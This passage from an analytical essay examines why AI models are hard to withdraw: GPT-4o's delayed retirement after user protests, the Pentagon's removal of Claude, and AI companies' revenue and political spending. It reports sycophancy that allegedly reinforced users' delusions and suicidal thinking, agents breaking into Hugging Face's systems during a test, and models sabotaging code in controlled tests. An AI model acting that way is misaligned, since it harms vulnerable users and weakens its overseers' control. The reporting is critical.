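The August protest therefore delayed the model's removal from ChatGPT by 190 days. OpenAI gave users two weeks' notice of the removal, which may not have been the "plenty of notice" that Altman had promised. When it announced further retirements in May 2026, it gave users 30 days' notice for one model and 90 for another.

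### What is known about the harm

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress or attachment in a given week. It also reports what psychiatrists and psychologists found when OpenAI asked them to compare replies from an updated GPT-5 with replies from GPT-4o in difficult conversations.

| | Share of weekly users | Reduction in undesired replies, GPT-5 against GPT-4o |
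|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% |

With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method could greatly change the estimates, and that its system flags some harmless conversations by mistake. The groups also overlap. The main limitation is that the figures cover everyone using ChatGPT at a time when GPT-5 was the default. They do not show how many people GPT-4o harmed, or whether the chatbot made anyone suicidal, because any service with hundreds of millions of users will include many people who were already in distress.

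The comparison between models is more relevant, but OpenAI had an interest in showing that its new model was safer. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77% of the replies. They judged a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had improved in October. On the company's automated test for emotional reliance, this version behaved as intended in 97% of cases and the August version in only 50%. If OpenAI had refused to restore GPT-4o in August, its users would have moved to the August version, which still needed a good deal of correction.

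Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested whether newer models really were colder. They wrote 14 conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, and ran each one five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An automated judge scored all 2,100 replies out of 10. The average empathy score was 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). In a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o's score for crisis detection was 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

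Keeman and Keeman conclude that what users experienced as lost empathy was a change in how the models handled risk. Their evidence is stronger for the difference in crisis detection than for this explanation. They tested GPT-5-mini, which is smaller than the model that replaced GPT-4o for most people. The messages were scripted, so no user in the experiment had a history with the model or could say whether a reply felt warm. An automated judge may also give two replies the same empathy score when a person would find one much more comforting.

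### The lawsuits

Several families have sued OpenAI over deaths they blame on ChatGPT. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued that August, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him and discussed methods with him. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Hagens Berman, the law firm representing his estate, alleges in *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Massachusetts* that he had spent hundreds of hours with GPT-4o, which had repeatedly confirmed his paranoid delusions. The complaint lists sycophancy as one of the causes. Adams's estate has sued separately in a California state court, which has joined the suit to a dozen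 similar cases.

In April 2026 a federal judge refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the ruling was about whether the federal and state suits could continue at the same time. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot had caused either death.

People were still filing new claims in late 2026. In July, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reported a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. On 16 October the campaigning law firm Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one by the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April. *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (LBCI, 2026)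 reports that they allege ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical discussions from January and failed to alert anyone when, on 30 March, he asked about ending his life. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT accounts more than six weeks before that conversation, so he was probably using a newer model by then.

These remain allegations. Even if courts accept some of them, a few terrible cases could show that GPT-4o was dangerous for certain people, but not how often it did harm or how many others it helped.

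### Who protested, and why

The protesters gathered on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and agreed on a set of categories. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. These figures include the 6% that did both. One user had named the chatbot Rui and felt that Rui could not exist on any other model.

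Lai also found that 28% of posts that mentioned losing the choice of model also mentioned users' rights or consent, compared with 15% of other posts. In the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", the share was 52%. Lai suggests that imposing the change turned private disappointment into collective protest. This is plausible and fits OpenAI's admission that the sudden removal was a mistake. But complaining about losing a choice is already close to talking about rights, so the association may partly reflect different ways of phrasing the same complaint.

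Wu covers a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into categories that Wu had defined. Posting reached its peak around the final removal in February. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping the model, and a post could count under two reasons:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
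|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its style or the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a history of working together | 11% |

Only 2% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about finding an alternative. Calls for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility were slightly more common than calls to restore the model.

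Both studies describe a small and unusually committed group. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each. Neither study includes people who missed GPT-4o but said nothing, or people who were glad to see it go. Wu's categories also need more checking, because only one person independently recoded a sample of 200 posts, and that check covered only the reasons posters gave. The percentages therefore give a rough idea of what protesters said, but not of what ChatGPT's users in general wanted.

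### Experiments on emotional reliance

In March 2025, before GPT-4o was withdrawn, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a randomised trial of emotional reliance on ChatGPT. They asked 981 people to use the chatbot, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type or speak to it, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than the rest.

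The researchers assigned the type of conversation but not how long people spent on it, so this last result could mean that heavy use made people lonely or that lonely people used ChatGPT more. Every participant also had access to the chatbot, so the trial can't show what would have happened without it. In a companion study, OpenAI analysed more than three million real conversations and found that emotional use was concentrated in a small group of heavy users.

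In experiments reported in late 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues had about 1,600 people discuss personal conflicts with either a flattering or a more neutral model. The flattering model made people more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues followed more than 3,500 people in trials lasting up to a month, using a model whose friendliness the researchers could adjust. People enjoyed the model less over time when it was tuned to seek a relationship with them, yet they grew more attached to it and more inclined to seek such company in future. Their psychological and social health did not measurably improve after a month of use. Neither team used GPT-4o, but their results together show that people can come to prefer a chatbot, and want more of it, without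 being better off.

### Two ways to read the protest

On one reading, the protesters were defending something of real value to them. They knew their own work and lives, and had compared GPT-4o with its successor every day. If a writer wants the old model back because the new one produces duller drafts, we don't need a psychological explanation. For someone who relied on GPT-4o for comfort, losing it overnight could itself be harmful, as abrupt changes can be for patients on opioids, though without the physical withdrawal.

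The opposite reading is that GPT-4o produced the attachment through the behaviour that needed correcting. A model trained to win approval will tend to win it, and its users will then sincerely defend it. *Daring Fireball*, a technology blog, took roughly this view of the grieving users and said they needed help no chatbot could give. It was more sympathetic to customers who had lost a tool without warning. A member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon went further in November 2025, calling GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" that he hoped would die soon. He later deleted the post.

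We can't fully tell these readings apart from the evidence, because under either one users would praise the model, miss it and ask for it back. Warmth can comfort a lonely person and also discourage them from looking for other company. It is also unclear how much of GPT-4o's warmth came from users' ratings. In its first account of the April update, OpenAI described ratings as a regular part of how it shapes its models, but in its second it described the reward for thumbs-up clicks as new. The company had also withdrawn that update months before the protest.

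A better test would randomly assign people to versions of a model that differed only in how readily the model agreed with them, take those versions away after some months, and later ask whether people still wanted them back. Allcott and colleagues did something similar when they paid people to leave Facebook, but nobody has published a comparable study of GPT-4o. The fall in GPT-4o's use to 0.1% is a poor substitute for such a study, because OpenAI had changed the default and closed the model to free users.

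On either reading, the model's popularity delayed its removal without the model planning to preserve itself. Training made pleasing answers more common, people who liked those answers came to rely on the model, and they persuaded OpenAI to restore it. Keeman and Keeman mention a researcher who considered this a safety problem in its own right, since a model tuned to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its withdrawal.

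This influence had limits, because OpenAI owned GPT-4o and could remove it whenever it was willing to disappoint some customers. By February 2026 removing it had become easier, although the protest was louder than before. Most people had moved to newer models, and OpenAI had made those models warmer in response to the August complaints, which gave users a closer substitute. But if some of what users missed was flattery, the warmer models may have had part of the same fault.

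## Claude in the Pentagon: how long it took to remove an AI model

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, within 180 days. The department missed that deadline by a few weeks and announced in early October that it had stopped.

The Pentagon removed Claude because of a dispute over terms of use, not because a proxy objective had caused harm. The case is therefore evidence only of how difficult it is for an institution to remove an AI model that its staff find useful, and not of how readily institutions notice such harm or act on it. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o by changing its own product, but the Pentagon was a customer and had to find a replacement. It began doing so while using Claude in a war with Iran.

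### How the military came to rely on Claude

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025, according to an Anthropic court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In July 2025 Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract. Claude became the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks. In March 2026 Reuters reported in Military Times that adoption had been strong and that people across the federal government thought Anthropic's models were more capable than rivals'.

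A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was to sift through intelligence reports, summarise them and pick out patterns faster than a human analyst could (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). Pentagon programmers wrote software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Claude was also part of Maven Smart Systems, a platform from the software company Palantir that analyses intelligence and helps the military target weapons. Maven relied on many prompts (written instructions to the model) and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code.

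### The dispute over permitted uses

In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's AI systems are not reliable enough to control such weapons. He accepted that the military should make operational decisions, and said the two bans concerned only "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

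Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, replied that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes an interview in which he said people must to some extent trust the military to act properly. He did not think one company should be able to overrule the armed forces.

The restrictions mattered because the two sides could disagree about what the law allows. If the law already barred both uses, the restrictions would have made no difference to either side. An anonymous source told Axios that Michael's last offer would have required Anthropic to allow analysis of Americans' locations, web browsing and finances, including data from commercial brokers (*Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, 2026). The government may be able to buy such data legally, but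 many people would still call that surveillance.

### The order to remove it

On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The label, which the government normally uses for companies tied to foreign adversaries, bars contractors from using the designated company's products in their work for the Pentagon. Sources differ on when the designation took effect. Reuters gives 3 March, Anthropic's petition refers to a notice of 4 March, and Fortune (2026) quotes a Pentagon statement of 5 March that made it "effective immediately".

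Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, set the 180-day deadline in a memo of 6 March, and it ran out on 2 September. The order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, as well as all contractors' work for the department. Only Davies could grant exemptions. She would consider them only for "mission-critical activities" with no viable alternative, and the unit asking for one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

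The memo called Claude an unacceptable risk in all of the department's systems, yet the military went on using it in the war with Iran. Officials may have thought the danger less urgent than the memo implied, or thought that stopping at once would be too disruptive. The exemption clause suggests that disruption was at least part of the reason, because it allowed for work that nobody could yet do without Claude.

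### What made switching expensive

The military has to certify a system before it can run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that this could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Another contractor said only that it could take months. Saunders had helped the military adopt chatbots, but his figure was one person's estimate. Some of this work was already under way. Elon Musk's xAI had received approval for classified use in the week of Hegseth's announcement, but in March Claude was still the only model in use on classified systems.

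Staff and contractors then had to rebuild what they had made with Claude. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, so someone has to retest each prompt. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven. Developers also expected to lose the agents (programs in which the model carries out several steps by itself) they had created to search large amounts of data.

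This part of the cost grew out of Claude's usefulness, since every successful workflow was one more thing to replace. The Pentagon's cost rose with use, much as the correction cost rises with the proxy gain in the earlier invented example. It kept rising after the order because some staff delayed replacing Claude and used it to build new workflows in the meantime.

Productivity also fell during the change, and some staff went back to searching data by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel. Nobody has published a measurement of the time lost. In September, an official said that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. He was describing the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, where he could not build agents or connect the AI to his inbox, so much of the gap would probably have remained even if the platform had offered Claude.

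Many staff did not want to switch. An IT contractor told Reuters that career employees hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor also said that xAI's model, Grok, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. One official said colleagues were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it.

Some staff delayed removing Claude because they preferred it, and others because they expected the ban to end. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to phase Claude out slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Waiting made sense for each agency, because the work of removing Claude early would be wasted if it came back. But when many offices reason this way, removal falls behind schedule whether or not there is a settlement.

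The administration gave them some reason to wait. On 2 September, when the 180 days ran out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic", but Michael wrote the next day that the company was still a supply chain risk, as Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*.

Some small contractors stopped using Claude faster. Within about a week of the ban, an investor at J2 Ventures said that ten of the firm's portfolio companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. These companies had large defence contracts to protect and probably fewer old systems to rebuild. The investor did not say how long the replacements took, so this shows only that the companies could stop using Claude quickly.

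Most of the evidence about staff comes from anonymous interviews in the first weeks, and people who disliked the order had more reason to talk to a reporter. Michael, who had reason to defend the order, said in September that the transition had "been great", that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that they found Grok far faster than both. The models had improved since March, so his account and the contractor's March account of Grok could both be right.

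### Forecasts and the outcome

The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month to begin moving away from the Anthropic tools in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June.

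On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, a spokesperson said the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*).

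The removal therefore finished between one and five weeks late, about seven months after the designation. Some of the late use may have been within the rules, since Davies could grant exemptions. Seven months is much less than Saunders's 12 to 18, probably partly because xAI already had approval and OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon soon after the talks with Anthropic collapsed. The department also controls its own certification and could give this work priority. If it saved time by checking the new systems less thoroughly, errors or security faults may appear later.

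The Pentagon may not have ended every use of Claude. On 20 November an interviewer on CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and also excluded supply chain activities and the uses that Anthropic refuses to allow. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a weak source that reposts the exchange, also quotes him from May on Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding flaws in software. He called it "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. He may have worded his November answer carelessly, or the Pentagon may still use Claude for work outside the categories he listed.

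### The court rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that one designation violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude.

The majority found it reasonable to treat Anthropic as a risk after it refused the two uses. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained AI models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This is an argument about dependence, because a supplier's restrictions can endanger an operation only if the operation needs that supplier.

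On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. It argued that the ruling had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

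Two days later the full court had still not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A victory for Anthropic would remove the legal bar, but the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude again. Michael ruled out the company's return in October (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The effort of switching would now count against Anthropic too, since the Pentagon would have to certify Claude again and adapt workflows it has just rebuilt for other models.

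### How much the rival suppliers mattered

The Pentagon can order its staff and contractors to switch together, whereas each Facebook user has to decide whether to leave without knowing what their friends will do. It can also afford to run old and new systems side by side, but it has to certify software for classified networks, which most companies do not. A typical company that was as determined as the Pentagon might therefore switch faster, but few companies would put up with months of disruption over a supplier's terms of use.

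The Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers. Several companies sold capable models in early 2026, but only Claude was in use on the classified networks. Michael called it a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, that the department had been "solely reliant on one model".

An invented example shows why both kinds of choice matter. Suppose a model saves an institution $10 million a month compared with working by hand, and a rival would save $9 million once fully in place. The institution bans the first model overnight. Adapting its workflows to the rival takes seven months and costs $20 million, and during that time the institution gets only half the original saving.

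| Situation when the ban begins | How the loss arises | Loss over two years |
|---|---|---|
| The rival already has certification | 7 months at $5 million, 17 months at $1 million, plus $20 million | $72 million |
| The rival needs 18 months to get certification | 18 months at $10 million, 6 months at $5 million, plus $20 million | $230 million |
| No rival exists | 24 months at $10 million | $240 million |

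Over two years, having an uncertified rival is little better than having none. An institution that wants to be able to remove a model should therefore have an alternative approved and in partial use before it needs one. That costs money every year and may look wasteful while the main model works well.

The institution could avoid most of the loss by keeping the old model until the new one is ready, as the Pentagon did, but it would have to put up with any harm the old model was doing. This was easier for the Pentagon because its dispute with Anthropic was over future uses the company would not allow, and Claude was still doing the work staff gave it. Seven more months with a model that was distorting intelligence reports would have been much worse.

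Without a rival supplier, the Pentagon would have had to accept Anthropic's conditions, try to force the company to drop them, or do without such a model. The exemption clause allowed critical work to continue where "no viable alternative exists", which could have described most of what Claude did if Anthropic had been the only supplier. The ban would probably have stayed formally in force while the number of exemptions grew.

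A single supplier would also have a stronger bargaining position. Anthropic used its position to defend two limits on how the military could use Claude, and many people would agree with those limits. Another company could use the same dependence to raise prices or refuse an inspection.

It is unclear whether competition gave the Pentagon everything it had demanded. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to allow any lawful use. But Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in July that its defence contracts do not permit mass domestic surveillance or the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. This is the company's own description, and the contracts may leave more to the Pentagon's judgement than Anthropic's terms did. If the description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits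 from OpenAI much like those it had rejected from Anthropic, and mainly gained the ability to replace either supplier.

Switching to a rival's model is less useful when the problem is a proxy that the whole industry shares. The Pentagon objected to one company's terms, and other companies offered terms it preferred. If it had objected to sycophancy, switching might not have helped, because any developer that trains its models on people's ratings may be rewarding flattery. An intelligence analyst whose model agreed with her too readily could go through months of certification and rebuilding and end up with another model that did the same.

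## The frontier AI companies: revenue, political spending and the question of rescue

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on selling access to their models, while Google and Meta also have advertising revenue. The Pentagon could remove Claude because Anthropic's competitors were able to replace it. Correcting the whole industry would be harder because so many American investors, suppliers and customers now depend on it.

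### What the companies count

The companies and their investors judge progress mainly by revenue, usage and scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. These are reasonable proxies, since customers rarely keep paying for something useless, and a model that solves harder problems can usually do more work. But a developer can raise a benchmark score by training a model on similar problems without improving it much at anything else. Revenue can also mislead, because when customers pay by the amount of text a model processes, a model that uses more text to reach the same answer brings in more money.

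Uber's chief technology officer said the company had used up its 2026 budget for two AI coding tools in four months, according to Blaze Media's *OpenAI wants to make its losses public property* (2026), an opinion column hostile to the industry. This shows that Uber's programmers used the tools heavily, but not whether the results were worth the money.

Companies often quote annualised revenue, which projects a year's sales from a recent period. In autumn 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, but investors believed it had reached $70 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explains that investors had applied a reported 70% rise to an August figure of $40 billion, which was apparently the wrong starting point. When the lower figure came out, shares fell in several companies, including Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for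 AI.

Quarterly revenue is a safer guide. Anthropic's figures come mostly from the company itself, which published its accounts in October before selling shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, and the figures marked with an asterisk in this table come from unnamed people or from press reports of an investor presentation. The main reports are Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

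| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion* | about $17 billion |
| Operating loss, same period | $10.9 billion* | $567 million |
| Future payments it has agreed to make | about $750 billion | about $417 billion |
| Customers | over 1 billion weekly users, about 100 million of them paying* | over 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in a year |

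The two companies have calculated revenue differently in the past, so the comparison is rough. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but about $72.4 billion of that came from accounting adjustments rather than spending, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing*.

Large customers, including more than half of the 500 biggest American companies, supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO*). Many pay for what they use and have no long contract preventing them from leaving quickly, but they would have to rebuild their prompts and automated tasks, as the Pentagon did.

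The companies themselves have less freedom to shrink. At its annualised revenue for November, OpenAI would need 15 years of sales to cover the $750 billion, even if it had no other costs. Anthropic would need about six years at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic warned investors that it could meet its commitments only if revenue grew, according to Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments*. A correction could take the form of slower growth, which would be very expensive for both companies because of the contracts they have signed.

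### Whether the harmful phase has begun

AI models have helped some people do their jobs better. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant to some of them before others. The assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced workers improved in speed and quality, while the most experienced became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. The tool used a much older model than today's, and one company's support desk is a narrow sample. Still, the staggered introduction makes the result more convincing than a survey of satisfied users.

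The evidence of harm comes from particular incidents. Families have blamed ChatGPT for deaths, and during a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In controlled tests, Anthropic has found models sabotaging code and helping with fraud, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Two-thirds of American voters said in a November exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, but that is a forecast, and many may have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills.

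Nobody has added up the benefits and harms, so it is unclear whether the industry as a whole has passed the peak in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, after which further optimisation of the proxy makes things worse overall. The companies clearly fit the first half of the pattern, because useful products have brought them influence. They may never pass the peak, but if they do, they will already be hard to correct, and some of the obstacles are visible now.

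### Two networks of political money

In the United States, companies and rich individuals can give unlimited sums to super PACs, political committees that advertise for or against candidates but may not give them money directly. Two networks of super PACs tried to influence AI policy through the 2026 midterm elections, which decided control of Congress.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors.

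Public First, which launched a few months later to oppose it, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it does not spend the money on elections. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Sledge traces this approach to Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. It raised a very large sum, attacked candidates who favoured strict rules and supported friendly ones in both parties. The money can also influence politicians whom the network never targets, because those who watch a colleague lose after millions of dollars of hostile advertising may decide to avoid the subject.

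Public First supports rules that would bind Anthropic too, which is some evidence against the idea that AI companies use their influence only to avoid correction. Stigler's theory of regulation suggests a less generous explanation, that an established company wants rules newcomers cannot afford to follow. The main federal bill on AI safety is only limited evidence for this explanation. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it would not apply to most new companies.

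### What the money achieved

NDTV Profit reported these results shortly after the election on 3 November, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 | 10 |
| Share who won | 85% | 59% |

Public First supplied the figure for its own spending. The writer Molly White's tracker lists only $79 million of AI super PAC spending on House and Senate seats, so the larger totals may include other costs.

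The win rates are weak evidence of how effective the money was, because Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who would have won anyway. Stan reports that it spent about $10 million in the general election, mainly on safe seats. Sledge found a week before the vote that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance. It can expect 42 winners even if its advertisements change no votes.

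Donors can still benefit from spending money in a safe seat, because the winner will sit in Congress for at least two years and may be more willing to take the network's calls. The money buys access rather than seats, and the value of that access depends on what the winners do later. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

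The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. In June he ran in a Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination still went to a supporter of regulation. Public First's candidate lost even though it spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, which is further evidence that advertising has limits.

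Leading the Future backed Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. NDTV Profit reports that it spent more than $4.1 million on her, while Stan puts the figure at $4.8 million. She lost the heavily Republican state to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Republicans did badly in many places that year, so one race cannot show whether the money hurt Graham, but Andrews evidently thought a connection with the industry was worth attacking.

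The networks also had trouble with their own supporters. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In October OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. On election day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. AI companies spent sums comparable to Fannie Mae's on politics, but they had much less goodwill when they started.

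### Federal law against state law

Pre-emption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so most American rules for AI companies come from the states. If Congress overrode those rules without replacing them, it would remove the corrections that already exist.

The industry and its allies have tried repeatedly to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws it considered too burdensome, as AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reported. In July the FTC proposed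 a policy statement under which laws like Colorado's AI Act would be invalid wherever they conflicted with federal rules.

None of these steps produced a statute, but the pressure may have had some effect. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, and the state replaced it in May, before any court ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Connecticut, by contrast, passed a broad AI law in 2026 despite objections from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group.

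The most serious attempt in Congress has come from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and admit independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). They introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

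After the midterms gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, Trahan began rewriting the bill. On 19 November she proposed that federal law should set a minimum standard and override only weaker state rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

There are good arguments for a national standard. At a debate in December, the trade group's president, Matt Schruers, pointed out that some state laws require websites to check users' ages while others restrict the personal information needed to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also said that small businesses suffer most from inconsistent rules. His association estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of this is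 extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to any long freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Opponents of regulation have an advantage in Congress because stopping a bill is easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats will have 56, and the president can veto whatever passes. But the industry cannot get the national rulebook it wants by blocking bills, because pre-empting state laws also requires a bill. The state laws remain in force while Congress is deadlocked.

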